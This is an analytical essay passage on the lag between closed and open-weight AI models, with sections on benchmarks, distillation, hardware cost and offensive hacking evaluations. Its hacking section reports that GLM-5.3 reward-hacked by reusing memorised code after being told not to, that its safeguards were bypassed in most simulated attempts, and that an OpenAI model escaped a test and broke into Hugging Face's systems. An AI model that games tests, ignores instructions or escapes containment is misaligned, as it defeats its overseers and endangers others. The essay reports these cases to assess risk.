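Public release of a model seems to matter most once the hardware is cheap. A powerful home computer could already have run Microsoft's speech models, but the public waited about six years for Whisper. The wait for an image generator was less than two years because one developer chose to publish it. The National Academies' *Information Technology Innovation* (2020) likewise describes open-source projects as an important way to make research results usable at low cost.

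Cheap hardware lets more developers reach a capability, which makes it more likely that at least one of them will publish it. The National Academies' *Key Lessons About the Nature of Research in Information Technology* notes that falling costs have greatly lowered the barrier to innovation. A forecast based only on what the leading company will do can therefore be badly wrong.

### Averages or causes?

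The best argument for relying on plain averages is that people who study one technology closely often become too optimistic about it. In *What if AI timelines are too aggressive?*, Lee (2025) recalls starting to cover self-driving cars more thoroughly in 2017, believing they were close to large-scale commercial use. In May 2018 Fiat Chrysler announced that Waymo would buy up to 62,000 of its minivans. More than eight years later, Waymo's fleet is about 4,000 cars. Lee's crude rule from 2013 has held up better than the view Lee formed after studying the industry in detail.

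An average of past cases also includes delays that nobody foresaw. A forecaster who knew only that computing capabilities tend to take decades to spread would have predicted the timing of dictation better than Dragon's own managers did.

But some detailed forecasts succeeded. The Bakers were right about when desktop computers would handle connected speech. In 2013, Brad Templeton, who writes about self-driving cars, was asked when robotaxis would reach London. He answered 22 June 2026, half as a joke but based on real predictions. That was close, since by that date companies were waiting only for approval. We should discount this success somewhat, because people advertise their good forecasts more than their bad ones.

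The causal approach has a more serious weakness. The table above has five conditions and only six cases, and we chose the conditions after learning how long each case took. With that much freedom, it is easy to explain any lag. A fair test would be to write down the conditions for a new capability before measuring its lag.

Even so, when a condition plainly applies, it should carry more weight than the average. If a developer has published a model's weights and the model runs on computers people already own, the private copy already exists, and the nine and a half years that chess took are irrelevant. The conditions also suggest ways to lengthen a lag, which an average does not. For example, a government may be able to influence whether a company releases a model.

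For hacking, most of the conditions point to a short lag. The models run on general-purpose AI chips, several developers publish weights, and an attacker can often tell immediately whether an attack has worked. A lag of months is therefore more plausible than the four-year average. For a capability that also needs laboratory work, self-driving cars are a closer match than image generators, and the lag could be many years. The statistics are still useful for judging how confident to be in these estimates. Past lags varied widely, which is a reason to plan for either estimate being several times too short or too long.

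## Language models: how far free copies trail the best models

Researchers can measure the lag for language models almost continuously, because new open-weight and closed models come out every few weeks and are scored on many of the same tests. Estimates from 2026 put the best open-weight models anywhere from about one month to ten months behind the best closed ones. Much of that range comes from differences in how people measure the lag.

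### Looking back from an open model

Researchers usually measure the lag by finding the first closed model that scored at least as high as a given open-weight model, then counting the time between the two releases. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with an index that combines many tests. The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score.

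The lag then grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. On 3 December, K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model, but it was 93 days behind. Amazon Ergo, the best from a US developer, was 177 days behind. Several other flagship models were two to six months behind when their weights came out, including Meta's Llama 3.1 405B (71 days), Kimi K3 (95 days) and DeepSeek-R1 (130 days).

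The lag looks shortest on the day an open model is released, and the 64 days measured for K3.1 Pro cover only the highest level of capability it reached. K3.1 Pro also passed the older Claude Fable 5, which came out on 9 June. Unless another open model matched Fable 5 first, people waited 148 days for a free equivalent, more than twice as long.

Averages over a longer period avoid this problem. In October 2025 Epoch AI found an average lag of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.3 months. In May 2026 it looked back from the best open-weight model available on each day of the year so far to see how much earlier the best models had reached the same level, and the average was four months. The method had changed slightly and the new figure is well inside the old interval, so this is weak evidence that the lag grew.

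The lag also varies widely around these averages. Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model for about seven weeks in 2024, while open models took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4.

### Why 8 points is not four months

Epoch AI's index gives each model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, a. A model's expected score on a benchmark is:

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

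A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how sharply scores rise as models improve. Because the index estimates all these numbers together, it can compare two models that were tested on different benchmarks.

In the May 2026 analysis, open-weight models were on average 8 points behind the best models, with a 90% interval from 7 to 11. Epoch AI compares this gap to the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. But OpenAI released those models eight and a half months apart, which is hard to reconcile with a lag of four months.

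The frontier's usual pace also implies a lag of more than four months. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), an analysis by a pseudonymous commentator, estimates that OpenAI's models gained 14.3 points a year and Anthropic's at least 18.1. Gaining 8 points would take 6.7 months at OpenAI's rate and at most 5.3 months at Anthropic's. The frontier would have to rise by 24 points a year for 8 points to equal four months.

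Most of the difference probably comes from how Epoch AI treats near-ties. Each score is an estimate, so Epoch AI recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. It counted an open model as caught up if it beat the closed model in at least 5% of the recalculations. An open model can pass this test even if it is probably a few points weaker. When the open model's best estimate had to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag rose to six months.

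Uneven progress can also make the gap in points and the lag in time change by different amounts. If a company releases a much better closed model tomorrow, the gap in points widens at once, but the best open model still matches the same earlier closed model, so the lag grows by only a day.

Defenders preparing for a dangerous capability should probably plan around the four-month figure, because it is closer to the earliest date when a free copy might be good enough. Six months is a better estimate of when a free copy probably will be good enough. The gap in points matters more if defenders are relying on the performance effect, where they have a better model than attackers, rather than the access effect.

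### One month behind or five

The lag also depends on what the tests cover. Kimi K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind the US frontier on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index when Moonshot announced it in July 2026, according to scaling01's calculations. On Epoch AI's index, a preliminary estimate of the lag was 4.4 to 5.3 months.

Agent tasks and short programming problems make up 58% of the first index, and Kimi K3 did well on both. It did much worse on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, where it trailed the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro. Moonshot published results from 35 benchmarks of its own choosing, and none of them seriously tested mathematics or the handling of very long documents.

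Forecasts based on a single index can be badly wrong. *Prediction*, a June 2026 blog post by Doubleword, which sells AI software, extrapolated one index and predicted that the lag would reach zero on 3 December 2026. Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on that date. The post also included better evidence that contradicted its headline. Across 18 benchmarks, the average lag had stayed just under five months for the whole period. The lag on programming had fallen from 15 months to one or two, but it had grown moderately on most of the other tests.

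### Public tests and private ones

The questions in a public benchmark may end up in a model's training data by accident. A developer can also train a model on many similar tasks, which may raise its score more than its general ability. Private benchmarks make this harder by keeping the questions secret.

Ihle (2026) compared open and closed models on 17 benchmarks. Open models were four to six months behind on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the private ones, so the public benchmarks understated the gap by almost a factor of two.

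Part of this difference may be an artefact of how the models are tested. People who run private tests often avoid sending their questions to a Chinese developer's servers and instead use another company that hosts the model. If that company runs the model badly, the model's score falls.

But other tests that developers probably didn't train for also show longer lags. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found in May 2026 that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind. Its nine benchmarks included a programming test it had built and a set of puzzles that is not fully public. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that open models were about seven months behind on a test of assembling IKEA furniture from photographs. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a similar lag for hacking.

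It is harder to establish how far developers deliberately tune their models to benchmarks. In *Import AI 465*, Clark (2026) suspected "benchmaxxing" because Kimi K3 was brittle in some ways. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which competes with Kimi K3's developer, Moonshot, but people with less at stake have noticed something similar. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) report that Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on their own tests, yet they still preferred Fable 5 for daily work. They attribute this preference partly to the better software Anthropic has built around its model.

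Interconnects AI, a newsletter about open models, presumes that the leading Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks than US developers do, because they want to be seen as close behind. But it considers it naive to attribute their results to overfitting alone, since the models are strong.

That seems right. Tuning would explain why the lag is longer on unfamiliar tests, but models that had only memorised answers would be more than eight months behind on questions they had never seen.

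### The months before release

All these lags start when a closed model becomes available to the public, but its developer may have had it for months by then. Cloutier and colleagues note that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release.

Anthropic's 2026 models show how much this can matter. Anthropic's employees could use Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February. The company announced it for selected partners in April, then released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June. On Epoch AI's index, scaling01 estimates 161 points for Mythos Preview and gives 160 for Fable 5, so the two were about equally capable. Kimi K3.1 Pro passed Fable 5 on Raschka's index in November.

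| Starting point | Date in 2026 | Time until the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's employees can use Mythos Preview | 24 February | 8.3 months |
| Anthropic announces Mythos Preview | 7 April | 6.9 months |
| Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public | 9 June | 4.9 months |

The comparison is rough because it combines two indexes and because K3.1 Pro may have existed for some time before Moonshot published it. Still, the lag is about 70% longer if measured from when Anthropic's own staff had the model. Those extra months help defenders only if the developer gives them access to the model or warns them about what it can do.

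The lag is measured against released models, so it can also shrink when the leaders withhold their best ones, even if followers have not caught up. scaling01 thought this explained part of Kimi K3's strong showing in July 2026, when US companies were unsure which models they could legally release.

### From two years to a few months

The lag was much longer for GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020 and offered only through its own servers. Two years later, Meta offered researchers a model of the same size, OPT-175B. BLOOM, a slightly larger model that anyone could download, followed in July 2022, 26 months after GPT-3. Few organisations had the chips or the experience to train such a large model. Models of similar size can perform differently, so the lag in performance may have been longer than 26 months.

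| Closed model | Open-weight model that caught up | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, May 2020 | BLOOM, July 2022 | 26 months or more |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | DeepSeek-V2, May 2024 | 14 months |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 7 months |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, January or May 2025 | 4 or 8½ months |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | 5 months |
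| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6 months |

The GPT-4 figure comes from Epoch AI, and most of the later ones come from Cloutier and colleagues. The fourth row has two lags because the tests give different results. DeepSeek-R1 matched o1-preview in January 2025 by Raschka's measure, but Cloutier and colleagues found that only an updated version, released in May, caught up. The last row has some independent support, since CAISI (2026) also judged GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as GPT-5.2.

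Cloutier and colleagues divide this history into three eras and conclude that open models catch up twice as fast in each new era. The table can be read more simply as showing that the lag fell steeply until about the start of 2025 and has since stayed at around four to six months. Three eras are very few for a trend, especially since each has its own set of tests. The 64-day lag for Kimi K3.1 Pro would be consistent with the lag continuing to halve, but it is a release-day figure.

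### How followers keep up

Followers have far less money for computing. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), did together, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). If training costs fall 15-fold a year, the rate used earlier, a developer with a tenth of the leader's budget would lag by about ten months. A five-month lag would correspond to a third of the leader's budget, so followers must be making up roughly a factor of three in some other way.

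First, developers who follow the leader spend less effort searching for ideas. Once one company shows that something is possible, others can put all their effort into reproducing it. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, and several competitors had their own within months, some trained with several times less computation. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, though little information about it was public.

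Published methods and staff who change jobs spread the details. Researchers have moved from OpenAI to the French developer Mistral, for example. But the leaders benefit too, because they read the same papers and can pay staff more. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use more computing power on experiments than on their final training runs, so copying has not removed their need to experiment.

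Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, helps followers more than leaders because only a weaker model has much to learn from a stronger one. It also takes little data. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from conversations with Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic has accused MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot of distilling Claude without permission.

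Much of the ability is lost if the student is too small. DeepSeek distilled R1, which uses 37 billion parameters for each token, into models of several sizes and tested them on a mathematics competition:

| Model | Parameters used per token | Score |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% |
| Large student | 32 billion | 72.6% |
| Medium student | 7 billion | 55.5% |
| Small student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% |

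Distilled models may also do well on particular benchmarks without being as good in general. A model that has to reason through long tasks usually needs a lot of practice by trial and error, which a teacher's answers cannot fully replace. Epoch AI guesses that distillation makes followers several times more efficient, but not ten times. That is consistent with the factor of three above, though there is little evidence for either number.

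Followers' budgets have grown too. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that the ratio of leaders' computing power to followers' has not changed much, which would explain why the lag has been fairly steady. Z.ai's revenue has doubled every year since 2022. It was only $105 million in 2025, but the company's market value rose from $7 billion when it went public to $65 billion in July 2026, so it should be able to raise much more money.

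### What could make the lag longer

The leaders may pull ahead in computing power. US companies are building data centres that cost tens of billions of dollars each, while US export controls limit the chips that Chinese developers can buy. Chinese developers could offset some of this by smuggling chips, renting them abroad or using better Chinese ones. Epoch AI thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years but is less sure about later years. Leading companies can also use their best models to speed up their own research before anyone else has access to those models.

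On Epoch AI's index, Moonshot's models gained 13.8 points a year, compared with at least 18.1 for Anthropic's. If both rates continued, an 8-point gap would grow to almost 17 points in two years, and Moonshot's lag behind Anthropic would grow from about five months to about eleven. But scaling01, who calculated these rates, also fitted trends to the Artificial Analysis index, and if those continued, Chinese models would overtake US ones in late 2027. Neither set of trends is a good basis for a forecast.

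Secrecy would remove some of the followers' advantages. Competitors cannot distil a model that its developer keeps for internal use or offers only to a few trusted customers. They would also find it harder to work out how the model was built without using it, though they could still learn that a task was possible from a public announcement.

The lag could also jump if a few developers stopped publishing weights. On 3 December 2026, it would have been 177 days instead of 93 if US developers had been the only ones publishing them. Meta released its Muse Spark model only as a service in April 2026, although its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had argued in a July 2024 essay that open models were the way forward. Alibaba has also shown signs of moving towards closed releases. But other developers have started publishing weights, as Baidu did after DeepSeek-R1's success.

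### Free to download, expensive to run

Most people could not run the best open-weight models even if they downloaded them. Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Epoch AI assumes that a compressed model needs 0.54 bytes per parameter, so its weights would take up about 1,500 gigabytes. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming card that cost just under $2,500 in August 2025, has 32 gigabytes of memory. Holding the weights alone would take 48 cards, which would cost almost $120,000, not including the computers to put them in. An organisation would normally use data-centre chips instead, which have more memory and faster connections.

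This obstacle has grown since July 2024, when Llama 3.1 405B, then a leading open model, would have fitted on seven such cards. The largest open models became about seven times bigger in two years, while the memory of Nvidia's top gaming card rose only from 24 to 32 gigabytes from one generation to the next.

In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that people with a single gaming card wait 6 to 12 months for a model small enough to run on it to reach the level of a leading model. It assumed that an RTX 5090 can hold a compressed model of about 40 billion parameters and still have memory left for the text the model is working on. OpenAI's o1, for example, scored 75% on a set of difficult science questions in December 2024, and a 32-billion-parameter model from LG scored 74% the following July.

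| Measure | Average lag to one gaming card |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 7.4 months |
| LMArena (users vote for the better of two answers) | 12.4 months |

Small models are especially likely to be tuned to benchmarks, so the lag in ordinary use may be longer. Users' votes, which do not depend on a fixed list of questions, also suggest a longer lag. However, small models were also improving faster than the frontier by that measure.

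A year later, open models that could run on modest hardware were still much weaker than the best ones. In September 2026, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the best open model 3 points behind the closed leader on the Artificial Analysis index. The best open model that could run on a single server was 10 points behind, and the best that could run on a single graphics chip was 23 points behind. In Mozilla's survey of 1,411 developers, the most common complaint about open models was the cost of infrastructure or computing (27%), while 17% said the models did not perform well enough.

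A user can run a model with less GPU memory by keeping most of the model in ordinary memory, which is much slower, or by compressing it further, which makes its answers worse. Paying a company that hosts open models is usually easier. One such company, Fireworks, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day in August 2026, according to Cloutier and colleagues. If a host bans a customer, the customer can use the same weights through another host.

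## Hacking ability: the lag measured in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have measured the lag for hacking better than for any other dangerous capability, partly because a test can check automatically whether a model has broken into a computer. Most estimates from 2026 put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed ones. In April 2026, the only model known to build sophisticated attacks on software by itself was closed and had very few users. By the end of August, anyone could download a model that could nearly do the same.

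### Seventy tasks and a simulated company

AISI used two kinds of test in its July 2026 study. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or working out what a program does without its source code. AISI sorts the tasks by how much experience a person would need to solve them.

| Level | Experience needed | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | A technical background, but little work in security | 18 |
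| Apprentice | 1–3 years in security | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3–10 years | 19 |
| Expert | Over 10 years | 8 |

Each model had five attempts at every task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. This was true at all four levels, though the eight expert tasks are too few to show a small difference. DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched the same older models when AISI used its full set of 96 tasks and allowed 50 million tokens for each.

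CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) used different tests and also put the model's hacking ability level with that of Opus 4.6.

AISI's second test had models attack simulated networks from start to finish. One network, called The Last Ones, imitates a company with about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

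GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. It kept up with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not a frontier model even when it was new. AISI's range of four to seven months therefore describes the best open model, and others can be further behind. The newest closed models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5, got much further than both open models and almost completed the whole attack, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

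AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. The lag seems to have fallen by about a third, but the newer figure comes from only two models.

The open models were also cheaper. On tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. A full-length run on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's runs did not get as far, so the last figure overstates its cost advantage. All these figures use the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open models through other companies, so the true costs may differ.

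The simulated networks had no defenders and little of the security software that a well-protected company would have. Models also faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The results therefore apply more to badly defended networks than to well-defended ones. These conditions probably affect the measured lag less, because they were the same for open and closed models. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter than it measured.

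### Why the lag is longer for whole attacks

Small differences in reliability add up over a long attack. Suppose a model completes each step with probability p, and a single failure ends the attack. Its chance of completing n steps is then:

p^n

A model that succeeds at 95% of steps does almost as well on short tasks as one that succeeds at 98%. On a 32-step task, however, the first would finish 19% of the time and the second 52%. Real attacks are easier than this calculation implies, because a model can often retry a failed step. But it has to detect the failure and change its plan, and a weaker model may be worse at that too.

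AISI could not tell whether models stalled because they lacked the security skill for a particular step or because they could not keep to a long plan. If planning is the problem, better general training would improve an open model's hacking even if its developer had no interest in security.

Short tests can also make followers look closer to the leading models than they are. *CyScenarioBench*, which describes how the security company Irregular tests models on attacks with many dependent steps, reports that existing hacking benchmarks are gradually reaching their ceiling. Once the leaders score close to 100%, a benchmark can no longer show how far ahead they are. Developers can also give a model far more practice on short tasks than on attacks that last for hours. Consistent with this, GLM-5.2 did best on short, self-contained tasks in Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security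 Benchmarks*.

The evidence for a longer lag on whole attacks is fairly thin. AISI gives less weight to its network results because they come from only a few networks. Another study measured models by how long their tasks take human experts, using estimates that ten professionals helped calibrate. According to a summary by 4o4-ai, the study found that GLM-5, an earlier model, was 5.7 months behind the frontier, which is between AISI's two figures.

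### From Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

AISI warned that its results did not predict whether open models would soon repeat the large jump that closed models had made in April 2026, but the answer became clear within weeks.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. Anthropic's later study of a Chinese competitor, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), describes Mythos Preview as the first model that could build sophisticated attacks on software from start to finish by itself. Epoch AI put it about seven months ahead of the earlier trend in hacking ability, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months, according to a summary by jc-aiwiki (2026). Anthropic gave access only to selected defenders, through Project Glasswing.

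OpenAI's GPT-5.5, also from April, became the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company considered the model so capable that it held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. During that time, only selected security partners could use it. Z.ai then published the weights under a licence that lets people use and modify them freely.

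If GLM-5.3 was as capable as Mythos Preview, the lag from first demonstration to public weights was about 4.7 months, or about six months counting from 24 February, when Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview. Z.ai's two-week delay accounts for about a tenth of the 4.7 months.

Z.ai caught up by reusing the base model of GLM-5.2 and making all the improvements in later stages of training, according to its model page, *GLM-5.3*. Hacking ability grew faster than Z.ai expected. GLM-5.3 came only two months after GLM-5.2 and scored more than twice as high on tests of exploiting flaws. Japan's AI Safety Institute later measured a similar gain, according to the news site 日本時事新聞 (2026). An unusually large jump at the frontier therefore does not guarantee defenders extra time before an open model catches up.

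Running a private copy of GLM-5.2 is expensive for one person but not for an organised group. Irregular gives the model's size as 750 billion parameters. With the compression assumed for Kimi K3 in the previous section, a model of that size would take up about 400 gigabytes, which would fit in the combined memory of 13 top gaming cards. The cards would cost a little over $30,000, and the computers to hold them would be extra.

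### Did GLM-5.3 reach the bar?

Four organisations compared GLM-5.3 with closed models in autumn 2026. Anthropic measured how often each model developed a working attack on a software flaw. CAISI estimated how far GLM-5.3 was behind the leading US models. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports both results and Irregular's. Epoch AI used a version of its capabilities index that includes only cybersecurity tests (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026).

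| Tester | GLM-5.3's result | Comparison | Level with Mythos Preview? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Working attacks in 12% of attempts | Mythos Preview: 14% | Nearly |
| CAISI | Best open-weight model so far at hacking | About four months behind leading US models | Probably close |
| Epoch AI | 160 points | Mythos Preview: 165; GPT-5.5: 162 | Not quite |
| Irregular | Completed 3 of 13 long attacks at least once | GPT-6 Astra: 9 of 10, on different tests | Not compared |

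CAISI, Epoch AI and Irregular all found that GLM-5.3 was the strongest open model they had tested, and that the best closed models were still ahead of it. The main disagreement is over whether it matched Mythos Preview. Anthropic's difference of two percentage points, between 12% and 14%, could easily be chance. If the attempts were independent, it would take about 2,200 attempts per model to distinguish those rates with 95% confidence.

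Epoch AI's index shows a clearer gap, though Mantell and Stewart warn that some models' scores come from only a few tests. No open model had reached Mythos Preview's exact score by 23 October, six and a half months after Anthropic announced the model.

Epoch AI's estimate that GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind the closed frontier may differ very little from CAISI's estimate of four months. Epoch AI counted back from October, when the weights had been public for almost two months. GLM-5.3 scored between GPT-5.4, released in March, and GPT-5.5, released in April. Counting from those releases to the end of August gives a lag of four to six months.

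The lag in months is also a poor measure of how much of the April jump GLM-5.3 had matched. On Epoch AI's index, the closed frontier rose from 157 points in March to 165 in April, then gained only 6 more by October. An open model with any score between 157 and 165 would have had almost the same lag in months. GLM-5.3 scored 160, so it had matched 3 of the 8 points.

GLM-5.3 was better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. Z.ai reported that the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can find known flaws. This was higher than the scores of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but it is weak evidence that GLM-5.3 had overtaken them, because Mythos Preview had already come close to the benchmark's ceiling. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on a test of exploiting flaws, compared with 78.0% for a closed competitor, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top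 US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

The lag may be longest for whole attacks. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that Irregular had seen similar progress in closed models beginning with GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. If GLM-5.3 only matched GPT-5.2, it was more than eight months behind on these attacks. The lag was shorter if it matched a later model.

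### Correct answers from memory

Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 reached some correct answers in ways that made its scores less trustworthy. In one test, researchers added flaws to open-source programs and asked the model to find them. The model had probably seen the original programs in training. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model reconstructed code from memory, and this code contributed to the result. Sometimes the remembered code gave the model an early clue, and sometimes it only confirmed what the model had already found.

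The model broke no rule by doing this, but the test probably overstates its ability to find new flaws. A model that remembers the original program can notice what the researchers changed. A flaw that nobody has discovered is already in the original, so remembering the program would not reveal it in the same way.

In a separate test, Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to output code from memory. The model repeatedly did so anyway and used the code to reach correct answers. Irregular calls this reward hacking, which means earning a good score while ignoring the purpose of the task.

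It is unclear how much this changes the lag. Irregular has seen closed models use remembered code too, so their scores may also be too high. The tests with remembered code were separate from the 13 long attacks, so they are no reason to dismiss the three attacks that GLM-5.3 completed. An attacker may not care whether a model obeys every instruction, but a company should care if it lets the model work on the company's own systems.

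Other evidence suggests that GLM-5.3 can find and use flaws in real software. Z.ai reported that the model found 2,436 flaws in 269 projects (SC Media, *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities*, 2026). Jaeho Lee of Epoch AI used it to develop working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each (*Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, 2026).

### Anthropic's interest and Z.ai's case

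Anthropic has a commercial interest in how people see GLM-5.3, because it sells closed models that compete with Z.ai's, and customers may prefer its models if they believe free ones are dangerous. Anthropic also chose the tests and used its own models for comparison. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, but never worked against Anthropic's protected Claude models.

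Even so, other testers' results support much of what Anthropic found. GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's 13 attack scenarios, and CAISI also called it the most capable open-weight model for hacking. The finding that a free model almost equalled Mythos Preview supports Anthropic's argument that powerful models need safeguards users cannot remove, though it does not obviously help Anthropic sell Mythos Preview.

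According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai argues that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced tools too, and that a few companies with closed models shouldn't control them. Z.ai trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work. Critics doubt that these protections will last once people can modify the model, and safeguards barely affected AISI's tests of earlier open models.

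Defenders also benefit. Of the flaws Z.ai reported, 1,097 were of medium to high severity, and some were about 40 years old. These are the company's own figures, and finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it. Z.ai also launched a service that uses GLM-5.3 to scan code for flaws. An organisation with its own copy of the model can check confidential code without sending it to another company, and no provider can cut off its access during an emergency.

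In July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a large website for sharing AI models. Hugging Face used an open model, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can help stop millions more. Papadatos, of the non-profit SaferAI, considers this overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. For example, a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, which a hospital cannot do.

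Both arguments depend on who is defending. A software company with its own security team could benefit from GLM-5.3 on the day of its release, but a hospital that relies on suppliers for updates may be exposed for months before it benefits.

### Have criminals used open models?

AI has already carried out real intrusions, but the best-documented cases do not involve open models. Booz Allen Hamilton's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) mentions a large espionage campaign, reported by Anthropic in autumn 2025, in which attackers used Anthropic's model Claude for almost all the work. Its second example, the Hugging Face break-in, also involved a closed model. The third is a series of attacks on government bodies in an Asian country, reported in August 2026 and attributed to suspected Chinese groups, for which Booz Allen Hamilton does not identify the model.

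In autumn 2026 Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects AI, argued that fears about open models had been exaggerated. More than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, he saw little public evidence that much had changed. He concluded that the world would have been "more or less fine", though with more attacks, even if Mythos Preview's weights had become public in April.

By the end of October Lambert was less confident. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) discusses a wave of serious software flaws made public that month, which some people called "Black October". Lambert still thought the industry would cope, but wrote that he was nervous about the prediction and was not a security expert. The wave is ambiguous evidence, because defenders also use AI to find flaws, and publishing a flaw is often the first step towards fixing it. An attacker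 who finds a flaw also still has to get it to work against a particular victim.

A more serious weakness in Lambert's argument about April is that defenders had a head start. By the time GLM-5.3's weights came out, selected defenders had been using Mythos Preview for nearly five months and had found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. A quiet September might mean that the danger was exaggerated or that the head start worked, so it cannot show what would have happened if attackers and defenders had received the model on the same day.

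As with image generators, misuse of private copies is much harder to detect than misuse of a service, so the lack of documented attacks is weak evidence that none have happened. Victims may be unable to tell which model an intruder used. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that private copies could help criminals with many parts of their work, since no single task holds most of them back. If so, the first sign of this misuse may be a general rise in attacks that nobody can trace to a particular model.

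It is also still early. By early December 2026, GLM-5.3's weights had been public for just over three months, whereas investigators confirmed the first illegal images from AI image generators ten months after Stable Diffusion's release.

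## Biological weapons and the steps that software does not supply

Image abuse requires only a computer, and much of a cyberattack is software too. A biological weapon also requires materials, equipment, laboratory skill and usually several people working together, none of which can be downloaded. We therefore need three dates: when a model first scores at expert level on written questions, when a private copy does, and when a model's help first lets an untrained person achieve more in a laboratory.

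For hacking, AISI puts the second date four to seven months after the first, and a model can then carry out much of an attack by itself. In biology, the first two dates have passed and were probably even closer together. No public trial has yet clearly shown that the third has passed.

### Expert scores since 2024

The first date depends on the kind of question. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, gives four possible dates.

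| What a model did for the first time | Date |
|---|---|
| Beat biologists with PhDs on open-ended questions | Early 2024 |
| Beat experts at working out why an experiment had failed | Mid-2024 |
| Wrote feasible instructions for an experiment | Late 2024 |
| Beat experts at giving advice based on photographs | Mid-2025 |

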